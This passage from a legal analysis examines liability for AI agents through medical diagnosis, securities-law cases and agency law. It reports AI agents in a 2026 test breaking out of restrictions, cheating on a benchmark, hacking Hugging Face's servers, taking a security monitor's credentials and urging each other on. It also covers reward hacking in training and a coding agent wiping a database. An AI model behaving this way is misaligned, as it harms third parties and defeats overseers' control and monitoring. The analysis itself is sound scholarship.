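The bill, like Opinion 512, assumes that a competent professional can catch the AI's mistakes. That is fair for invented citations, because anyone with a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two. It takes longer to judge whether the argument built on the case is any good, and busy people skip even the citation check.

Diagnosis is harder to check. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

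| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent.

A doctor who is right about a third of the time is poorly placed to correct a system that is right five times in six. Review improves the result only if the doctor corrects more answers than they spoil. Suppose the system diagnoses 100 of the hard cases and gets 83 right. If a reviewing doctor wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct answers (about eight) and catches a third of the 17 wrong ones (about six), the total falls to 81, even if the doctor then gets all six right.

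Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, only slightly more than the 74 per cent scored by those who could not, even though GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. The trial was small and used an old model, and doctors may since have learned to use such tools better.

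A doctor's review still has uses that these scores do not measure. A doctor can see that the patient is frightened or has left something out, and can refuse a treatment that makes no sense for this person. The patient can also sue the doctor. But if the doctor cannot judge the diagnosis, their signature helps the patient get compensation for a mistake without offering much protection against it. Under the Cures Act, a system that doctors have to rely on in this way should count as a device, and the FDA should want evidence that it works rather than accept the doctor's signature as a substitute.

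### When is it negligent not to use AI?

If the AI is much better than the doctor, a patient with a missed diagnosis may ask why the doctor did not consult it. The Microsoft study alone would not be enough to win that case. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) indicates that the doctors in the study were generalists working alone. A real hospital would call in specialists for cases this hard. The study also did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston. In *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), the medical reference service epocrates advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until trials have followed real patients.

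American courts have traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard, so a doctor who does what most colleagues do is usually safe. *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is an exception. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and a woman of 32 lost much of her sight. The Washington Supreme Court held her doctors negligent anyway, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed the decision, but an AI second opinion may soon be as simple, cheap and harmless as that test. The ABA thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use AI to do certain tasks competently.

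Doctors would then face claims both for following the AI when it was wrong and for overruling it when it was right. The second kind could be easier to prove, because the software would have a timestamped record of the correct diagnosis. Cautious doctors might respond by always agreeing with the AI, which would make their review worth very little.

### If an accountant had supervised the invoice agent

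Suppose the car-hire firm had hired a licensed accountant from an outside practice to supervise the invoice agent. She let the agent search the firm's old files, and every evening she looked over a list of the payments it had made.

A licence does not make the accountant strictly liable, so the supplier would still have to prove that she was careless, and it should be able to. Accountants' professional standards require them to supervise the work they are responsible for, and she could not defend herself by saying that the software chose to use the login. A list of payments would not show a break-in, and by the evening the records would be gone. She could have supervised the agent usefully, without understanding the model, by limiting the files it could open or making it ask before using a login.

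Her main defence is that the supplier was not her client. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants owed no duty of care to a lender that had relied on their audit. The supplier can answer that it did not rely on anything she wrote, and that an agent under her control destroyed its records. The supplier should win if the court treats the records as property, but she may escape liability if the court sees only a financial loss.

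The accountant's licence would help the supplier collect the money. As a person, she can commit a tort, so the practice that employs her would be vicariously liable for the $2 million. The practice probably carries insurance. The supplier could also complain to her licensing board and could still sue the car-hire firm for leaving the login in its files.

If the RISE Act were law, the developer and the software company would claim immunity, provided they had disclosed the failure rate, but they might not get it. The bill covers output or actions that are "false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive, or incomplete", and failures to do what the product is supposed to do. Those words suit bad advice better than a break-in. If a court read them broadly enough to cover the deletion, the supplier could recover only from the accountant's side and the car-hire firm. If the accountant had restricted the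 agent properly and it had found another way in, she would not have been negligent, and her licence would not help the supplier.

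## How has securities law dealt with trading algorithms and automated advice?

Financial regulators have had to supervise trading software that places thousands of orders a second, too fast for any professional to check them first. They require firms to keep controls on the software regardless of anyone's intent, they look for a trader's intent in the instructions given to a programmer, and they hold firms that sell automated advice to the duties of a human adviser.

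### Limits on orders before they reach the market

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading. Investors normally reach an exchange through a broker, and some brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended this practice by imposing duties on every broker or dealer with direct access to an exchange.

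The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to have controls that reject any order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of bounds or because they duplicate earlier orders. If a customer with a $1 million limit has already used $950,000, the software should refuse an order for another $100,000, whether the cause is a typing error, a fraud or a bug. The broker must manage these financial controls itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

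The controls only have to be "reasonably designed", so this is not strict liability. But the SEC does not have to prove that anyone meant harm, that anyone lost money or that a particular failing caused a loss. A supplier suing in negligence has to prove both the loss and what caused it.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American-listed shares, was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight did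 not retest Power Peg after the change.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. No one else checked the work, and Knight did not require a second person to do so.

Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on these. When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders and kept sending them after it had filled the customers' orders. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

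The orders continued for about 45 minutes. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

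The Market Access Rule was already in force but did not prevent the kind of accident it was written for. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking it since at least July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed existing controls without asking what would happen if the order router malfunctioned, and its chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of Knight's own loss, so other brokers must have learned more from the loss than from the penalty. A firm whose invoice agent destroys someone else's records bears no such loss unless the law makes it pay.

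The European Union's rules are more specific. Under MiFID II, a law in force since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator and, if it asks, describe their strategies and limits.

| Safeguard | Knight in August 2012 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking excessive orders | A $2 million limit on the account that received the trades, with no link to anything that could block orders | Automatic limits on price, value and volume before an order leaves the firm |
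| Noticing trouble | A monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts | Alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | No procedure for halting the router | A "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders |
| Installing new code | No second check | Testing away from the live market, then a launch within set limits |

The American rule leaves more of this to the broker, which makes the rule easier to apply to new technology. But a detailed list might have made it harder for Knight to overlook its router.

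### Finding intent in a program's design

Fraud claims require evidence of people's state of mind as well as their controls. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under the main securities fraud rule must prove scienter, not just negligence. When software did the trading, investors must show that the people who commissioned or used it had scienter.

Prosecutors charged Michael Coscia, who traded futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date), under a statute related to the securities laws. The statute makes it a crime to "spoof" the futures market by placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades on it. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) describes one round of copper trading that lasted about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's program offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price. It then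 placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and sold the five contracts. Next it did the reverse, offering 184 contracts at falling prices so that it could buy five back more cheaply, and cancelled the large orders. The program did this tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made Coscia $1.4 million.

The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders as soon as someone began to fill them, once the small order had gone through, or after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. The trading records fitted this design. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 per cent of the large ones.

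Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders anyway. Judge Ripple replied that the crime depends on the trader's intent when placing the order. An honest trader may cancel because something has changed, whereas Coscia never wanted anyone to fill his large orders. The appeal court upheld his conviction and three-year sentence. In August 2025, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders, the same court held that spoofing is fraud (Quinn Emanuel, *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*).

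Using software probably made Coscia easier to convict. A trader who cancels orders by hand can claim he kept changing his mind, but that is hard to believe of someone who had the reasons for cancelling programmed in advance.

Suppose instead that Coscia had told an AI agent to make as much money as it could, and the agent had learned the same pattern from experience. No programmer could testify that Coscia had asked for a decoy. Prosecutors would have to prove that he knew what the agent was doing and let it continue. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough for spoofing. The agent's logs would help prosecutors only if Coscia had read them, which gives traders a reason not to read them. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but usually only when the defendant already had strong suspicions.

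European law partly avoids this problem. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats an order as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply or demand, and regulators can impose fines without proving intent. An agent that had learned to spoof as Coscia did would probably put its firm in breach.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Some harmful strategies involve no false signal. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few well-informed speculators trade repeatedly. In each round, they learn what an asset is worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Other traders buy and sell at random or respond only to the price, which a market maker sets. If the speculators compete, they trade aggressively on what they know, and the price moves close to the asset's true value. If they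 all hold back, the price moves less and they share a larger profit, but each could then make more in the short run by trading more aggressively.

A separate learning algorithm controlled each speculator. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Each kept a table of how profitable every possible trade had been in different conditions. They traded at random at first, then increasingly chose whatever had worked best. Across a wide range of settings, they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than traders competing with one another would.

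The algorithms came to collude in two ways, one of which arose when there was little random trading and the last price therefore revealed whether someone had traded aggressively. They learned to trade cautiously while prices moved moderately, and to switch to aggressive trading after a sharp move. The switch punished traders for abandoning cautious trading, as it would in a human cartel.

When random trading made prices too noisy for this, the algorithms colluded through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive trading earns $10 a round on average and cautious trading earns $8. After a few unlucky rounds, an algorithm may estimate that aggressive trading earns only $6. It then trades cautiously and seldom tries aggressive trading again, so it does not discover its mistake. A lucky run has a less lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps trading aggressively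 and soon finds that its estimate was too high. If every algorithm has the same bias, they all trade cautiously.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it cannot happen without agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the word, and American antitrust law also focuses on communication or shared intent. But the lack of agreement is also why the Wharton paper's result matters, since other investors would get worse prices and existing law would barely address the problem. A rule against false signals would not help either, because a speculator who trades cautiously is not sending any.

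The simulation shows that such collusion is possible, but not that it happens in real markets, which have more traders and more varied software. Some evidence suggests that newer systems can behave similarly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on trading, describes simulated auctions in which AI agents acting as sellers tended to collude more when they could communicate directly. Their behaviour also varied with the model and with instructions about oversight and urgency. The review adds that markets can cope with naive traders if their errors are independent. Those errors may not be independent if many firms use the same few models.

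### Automated advice

An investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty, a duty to act in their best interest. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could act against an adviser for hiding a conflict of interest even if it did not prove that the adviser meant to injure clients.

Robo-advisers ask clients online about their goals and finances, then use software to choose investments. In February 2017 guidance, the SEC's staff treated the firms that run them as advisers with the usual fiduciary duty. The staff suggested that these firms explain the algorithm's assumptions and limits, and say when a human might override it. The firms' questionnaires should gather enough information and catch contradictory answers, as a human adviser would in conversation. The firms should also test the code before using it and monitor it afterwards.

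The largest case so far concerned a conflict of interest in Charles Schwab's robo-adviser. In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty and $52 million in repaid profits and interest. The robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept between 6 and about 30 per cent of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a higher rate than it paid the clients. From 2015 to 2018 Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined how much cash they held, although its own analysis indicated that the cash would reduce their earnings in most market conditions for the same risk. The subsidiaries settled without admitting or denying the findings.

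People at Schwab had chosen the cash levels, so the SEC could find the conflict in the company's documents. Such a conflict would be harder to find if a firm trained a system to increase revenue and the system learned which suggestions made clients trade more. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for such cases. It would have required brokers and advisers to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests first and, if so, to eliminate or neutralise the effect rather than only disclose the conflict.

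The proposal was a promising answer to the problem of intent because it would have applied to what a system did even if nobody had planned it. But it covered almost any method that predicted or guided investors' behaviour, and critics complained that this could include a simple spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 other proposals. Advisers still owe a fiduciary duty, but firms no longer face the prospect of a specific duty to look for conflicts of interest that their software has learned.

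### AI agents at brokers

Regulators have since relied on existing duties. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC's examination priorities, released in October 2026, include checking whether firms' use of AI fits their fiduciary, compliance and supervisory duties. The priorities contain no new rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has likewise reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

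The most detailed advice comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under SEC oversight. FINRA's *GenAI* guidance for 2026 explains that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral, so a broker must supervise its use of AI as it supervises the rest of its business. It warns that agents may exceed their authority, and that their reasoning may be hard to trace. A badly designed reward function, the measure of success used in training, could also lead an agent to harm investors or markets. FINRA leaves this alignment problem to the broker, who may have had no part in the training.

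FINRA's report for 2027 suggests firmer precautions (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). An agent should have narrow access to the firm's systems and no access to those for trading, payments or changing customers' accounts. The firm should keep detailed logs and decide who has authority to shut the agent down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Brokers may not follow these suggestions for long. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* already lists agents that devise and carry out trading strategies, which requires access to trading systems.

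### What other fields could borrow

Limits set in advance are the easiest of these methods to copy. A company could cap what an agent spends and how many records it deletes in an hour, and block any login that is not on an approved list. Separate software would enforce the limits, so nobody would have to predict what the model might do. The agent must not be able to change that software, since an agent that can find an old login may also find a way to raise its own limit. Limits also suit some tasks better than others. A program can compare the price and size of every stock order with a limit, but a simple limit could not always distinguish a sensible email promising a refund from a disastrous one.

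The Market Access Rule also depends on institutions that most industries lack. Orders reach an exchange through registered firms, so the SEC knows whom to inspect. Those firms must hold capital and keep records, and examiners can visit before anything goes wrong. By contrast, no regulator inspects a car-hire firm's office software. If a legislature copied the rule without creating a supervisor, a breach would usually be discovered only after someone had lost money, when the victim could often sue in negligence anyway.

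Looking for intent in a program's design can work when people write down what they want from the software, as in an AI agent's standing instructions. It works less well the more of the system's behaviour is learned. Fiduciary duties could sensibly cover an AI assistant that manages someone's money or legal affairs, but they protect the client, not third parties.

### If the car-hire firm were a broker

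Suppose the car-hire firm had been a registered broker when its invoice agent deleted the supplier's records. The Market Access Rule would not apply, because the agent sent no orders to an exchange. There was no fraud, because nobody at the firm tried to deceive anyone, and the firm owed the supplier no fiduciary duty, because the supplier was not its client.

FINRA might investigate how the firm supervised the agent. But its supervision rule mainly concerns compliance with securities law, and paying suppliers is ordinary office work. Even if FINRA imposed a fine, the supplier would not receive the money. If the firm's controls were reasonably designed and the agent bypassed them, the firm would probably not have breached the rule.

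The supplier would have to sue the broker in negligence, as it would any other firm, but it would have better evidence. FINRA's suggestions don't bind a court, but they indicate what a careful broker would do. This broker had let an agent with access to payments search its old files. If the broker kept the logs FINRA recommends, they should show when the agent found the login and whether anyone could have stopped it. A court would probably find the broker negligent, although the supplier would still have to overcome the rule against recovering purely financial loss. The supplier would also have a better chance of collecting the $2 million, because brokers must hold minimum capital.

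## Where does the comparison with a human delegate break down?

Businesses that delegate work to employees rely on certain facts about people, and so do the legal rules on delegation. Employees usually know what they are doing and why, they worry about losing their jobs, and one employee's errors do not usually coincide with everyone else's. An AI agent can do the same work without sharing these traits, and each difference weakens a particular legal rule.

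### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were not supposed to access the internet or communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, though no human had told them to.

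The agents were trying to cheat on the test by searching other companies' systems for solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Many agents kept hacking for days after finding the right answer because they believed the marking also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

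Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to an independent investigation by the research institute METR (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). They ran code on 41 of its live servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anthropic then checked its own test records and found that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

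### Intent

Many crimes and some torts depend on what the defendant meant to do. At a Senate hearing in September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking the reports on the Hugging Face incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Without the substitution, prosecutors may have nobody to indict. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in the Perplexity case, they must prove that the defendant's unauthorised access was intentional or knowing. Justice Department policy requires them to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look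 to this statute as it stands. Ohm also told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears existing law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about the statute. They think running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the outside world might be reckless, and one of the statute's provisions covers reckless damage. But that provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the access itself must still be intentional.

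They also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers. He had meant the program to get into computers he had no permission to use, though he had not meant to do damage. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had set a test that was supposed to stay inside the company. A victim who sues under the statute has the same difficulty, because the right to sue depends on a violation.

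Repetition may support a better argument. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its models might do this. But a company can know that its models sometimes break out without knowing that one will break into someone else's computer during a particular test. Criminal lawyers usually call that recklessness. It would count as knowledge only if break-ins became so common that the company was practically certain of another.

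A lawsuit against OpenAI will test some of this. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in California on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness normally means suspecting the truth and avoiding confirmation, which may be hard to prove against staff who looked into the warnings and misjudged them. The group's other claim, of an unfair business practice, looks stronger because it should not require proof that anyone intended a break-in. The group has asked for an injunction, so a win would change how OpenAI tests its models but would not compensate Hugging Face.

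Some scholars think an AI agent's lack of human intentions matters less than it seems. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts can ascribe intentions to AI agents that have none, or hold them to objective standards, as Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026). An objective standard measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. The people and companies using the AI would be liable for conduct that fell short. Gervais and Nay, in an article discussed by the law firm Jones Walker, add that courts already infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

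The comparison with corporations is imperfect, because a corporation's intent normally comes from someone who works there, and nobody at OpenAI intended this attack. Ayres and Balkin's approach works well in civil cases, where negligence is already an objective standard. It is less suited to serious crimes, because a person could go to prison for something they neither intended nor knew about. Weil's warning is therefore more persuasive about criminal law than about compensation, since Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence.

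The AI agent's lack of intent also affects the supplier in the invented case. An employee who deliberately deleted the supplier's records would have committed an intentional tort, and the rule against recovering purely financial loss is less likely to block such claims. Because an AI agent deleted them, the supplier has to sue in negligence, where that rule could defeat its claim.

### Punishment

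Unlike an employee, an AI agent that misuses a login has no job, savings or freedom to lose. Kolt explains that the usual ways of controlling a delegate, such as performance pay, damages and dismissal, do not work on software as they do on people. A company can switch an agent off, but it may hesitate if its business depends on the agent.

Engineers could try to build an agent that cared about money or freedom, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a reason to put its interests ahead of its user's, which is the conflict agency law tries to prevent. One that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. In any case, many agent failures come from incompetence. A customer service agent that gets an unfamiliar refund policy wrong would not do better if it feared being fired.

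This difference removes the delegate's personal liability. An injured cyclist can sue a delivery driver as well as the employer, which gives the driver an extra reason to be careful. When the delegate is software, only companies and their staff have that reason. The loss is modest, since few employees could pay a large award and companies can respond to their own liability by training the delegate to take more care.

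Axios reports that OpenAI's training encouraged some agents to use methods they were not supposed to use, because it sometimes rewarded them for completing tasks that way. One agent, assigned to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. An employer that paid staff bonuses for copying a rival's files should expect them to copy more. A court could treat careless scoring in training like the bonus scheme, as evidence against the company that designed it.

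Desai and Riedl think that software can be controlled without the fear of punishment. According to The Regulatory Review, they argue that the technical systems around an agent already constrain it in ways arguably stronger than the law constrains human agents. For example, software normally cannot open a file without permission, whereas a clerk can still pick up the key to a cabinet her boss has forbidden her to open. Desai and Riedl would also have the agent explain its plan before acting, so that the user could catch a mistake.

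The Hugging Face incident counts against this argument but does not refute it. The agents got past technical controls that were supposed to contain them, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and left an indirect route to the internet. A locked-down invoice agent with access to one folder would have had far fewer openings to exploit. Still, a company cannot assume that a control will hold against an agent that is good at finding security flaws.

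### Loyalty

The duty of loyalty depends on knowing whom a legal agent works for. An AI agent works for its user, but the developer trained it and may keep adjusting it. The Regulatory Review points out that a developer could instruct a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it, without the shopper ever seeing those instructions. Kolt raises the case of a customer's agent negotiating with a seller's agent when the same company built and runs both. A human negotiator acting for both sides would normally need informed consent from both.

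Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers "shadow principals" because they persistently influence the agent. Agency law has no category for them, so courts have no clear basis for imposing some duties on them. She would rework the duty of loyalty to cover them. Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, which would require an agent to explain how its actions served the user.

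Lee's proposal seems more useful, because an agent that favours a retailer may also give a misleading explanation. Human advisers have had divided loyalties for centuries, and courts and regulators have mostly dealt with them through disclosure, consent and duties on the firm. Schwab itself owed the duty of loyalty, so the SEC did not have to ask whether its robo-adviser was loyal. This approach is harder to apply when a system has learned to favour its developer although nobody there asked it to.

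A duty of loyalty does little to protect third parties. The invoice agent entered the supplier's system while trying to get the car-hire firm's invoice settled, so it was not disloyal to the firm. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents for high-stakes work to obey the law, even when breaking it would help the user. Such an agent should have stopped when it found the old login. Their proposal would protect the supplier better than a duty of loyalty could, provided developers can reliably train agents this way.

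### Supervision

A claimant who alleges negligent supervision must show that a careful supervisor would have stopped the harm. Cohen and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,000 actions at Hugging Face in under two days. That is an average of at least one every ten seconds or so. The coding agent at PocketOS wiped the company's database in nine seconds. No supervisor could read and judge each step at that pace, and a firm that hired enough people to try would lose the savings it wanted from the agent.

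Speed is only part of what makes agents hard to monitor. Kolt notes that agents may take unintuitive actions, and that some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to evaluate even with time to spare. Kolt quotes three other law professors on the "basic tautological challenge" of having humans monitor systems designed to outperform them.

Companies can use other AI systems as monitors, and OpenAI now uses much more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning. But monitors can have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

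In one respect, agents are easier to supervise than people. Software can record everything it does, and many models write out their reasoning as they work, which employees rarely do. OpenAI's investigators could read that one agent had described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before reasoning that it still served the goal. However, written reasoning is not always accurate, and reviewing it later does not undo harm such as the deletion of records.

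If nobody can watch an agent closely enough, courts can expect a careful firm to limit what the agent can do before it starts, as brokers must with trading software. A firm that gave wide powers to an agent it could not supervise might be negligent for that reason alone. The rule on supervision would survive, but supervising an agent would be more like designing a safe workplace than watching a worker.

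### Errors that happen together

Suppose 1,000 firms each employ a clerk who has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly deleting a supplier's records, at a cost of $2 million. If the clerks make their mistakes independently, the firms will together average one deletion a year, and a year with more than five will occur less than once every 1,000 years on average.

Now suppose that each firm uses a copy of the same AI agent instead. An update to a popular accounting program causes every copy to delete records on the same morning. If this happens one year in 1,000, the average loss is still $2 million a year, but it arrives as a single loss of $2 billion. This is the extreme case, because real firms have different files and settings, so some copies would not make the error. But Kolt cites earlier work pointing out that one trained system, unlike a clerk, can be duplicated without limit.

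This weakens one reason for making employers pay for their employees' torts, which is that a business can spread the cost over time or insure against it. Each car-hire firm in the example might manage its own $2 million loss, but the software company behind all the agents could not pay $2 billion if the firms passed their losses back to it. Checking also becomes less effective, because a second copy of the model may approve the first copy's mistake.

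Besides failing in the same ways, agents can influence one another. At Hugging Face, one agent paused because it thought the task did not permit harm to a real company's systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Human employees also persuade one another to act, but seldom in groups of 700 working around the clock.

Copies do have the advantage that a developer can correct them all at once. A firm that discovers a bad habit among its clerks has to retrain each of them, and other firms may never hear about it. The first report of an agent misusing a login gives its developer notice of a flaw in every copy, and a developer that did nothing would look careless if a second report came in. Being able to correct every copy helps only if there is enough time between failures for somebody to act.

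### Harm without a wrongdoer

Vicarious liability requires a tort by the employee, and the Institute for Law & AI also raises this objection against scholars who would apply the doctrine to AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues would get around it by imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. A court could then find that the invoice agent had broken a duty not to enter the supplier's system, and a legislature could make the car-hire firm liable for the breach.

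Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, would stop looking for a wrongdoer when human and machine contributions are too entangled to separate. They favour strict liability for the business concerned, or no-fault compensation schemes for particular sectors. This would spare claimants a difficult inquiry into causation, but it should not be a reason to skip that inquiry when it is easy. Humans were to blame in both of the best-known incidents of 2026.

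OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The security team opened an investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage, but its leaders were unaware of the message board |
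| By 8 July | Staff had rebuilt the affected system, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to the agents, eight days after they had begun breaking into Hugging Face's servers |

OpenAI says in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Courts are not supposed to judge care by hindsight, but one team had seen in May what the security team needed to know in July, and a careful company would have passed that information on. Hugging Face would have a credible claim in negligence, though it would face the usual dispute over financial loss.

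At PocketOS, someone had left an access token in a file that the agent could read, and the token was powerful enough to delete the backups. That would have been risky even with a new human employee. The blame might lie with PocketOS for storing the token there, or with whoever decided what the token could do. PocketOS could still be at fault even if, as its founder replied, the agent found the access, because a careful business considers what an agent could find. Cursor might also be at fault if it could easily have made the agent ask before deleting anything. A claim against Anthropic would require proof that better training was available, which is usually difficult to establish.

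The car-rental businesses that used PocketOS's software were in a worse position than PocketOS, because they had not chosen to use the agent. If a human engineer at PocketOS had carelessly wiped the database, PocketOS would have been responsible for the engineer's carelessness. Because an AI agent deleted it, the businesses would have to show that a person at PocketOS was careless, or rely on their contracts. In this case they could probably find such a person. But if PocketOS had secured its tokens, kept separate backups and required approval for deletions, and the agent had still deleted the database, they would have no one to blame.

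### Better evidence or a different rule?

Better evidence would solve much of the problem of supervision and loyalty. Logs can show when an agent went wrong and what its user had allowed it to do. A developer's hidden instructions can show whether the agent was favouring someone other than its user. Training records can show whether the company rewarded the behaviour it now calls unexpected. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can help them answer a charge of recklessness. The same document would help a claimant if the company had identified the risk and gone ahead anyway.

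An agent's indifference to punishment does not require a new rule either, as long as the companies behind it have to pay and can change how it behaves. On these points, Herbosch is right that tort law needs to be refined more than replaced.

When a company's agent breaks into someone else's system unprompted, no evidence can show that anyone intended the break-in, because nobody did. If Congress wants hacking law to cover such companies, it will have to change what prosecutors and victims must prove, and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would be a start. Errors that many agents make at once also need a rule made in advance, because even a perfect record of why 1,000 agents failed would not provide the money to compensate their victims.

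The case for a different rule is clearest when harm occurs and no one did anything wrong, because better evidence can then leave the victim worse off. If complete logs showed that the developer, the software company and the car-hire firm had all been careful, the supplier would lose its negligence claim sooner and with less room for argument. Ohm praised the flexibility of the common law at the Senate hearing, but Roll Call reports that he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

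## What new liability rules have been enacted or proposed?

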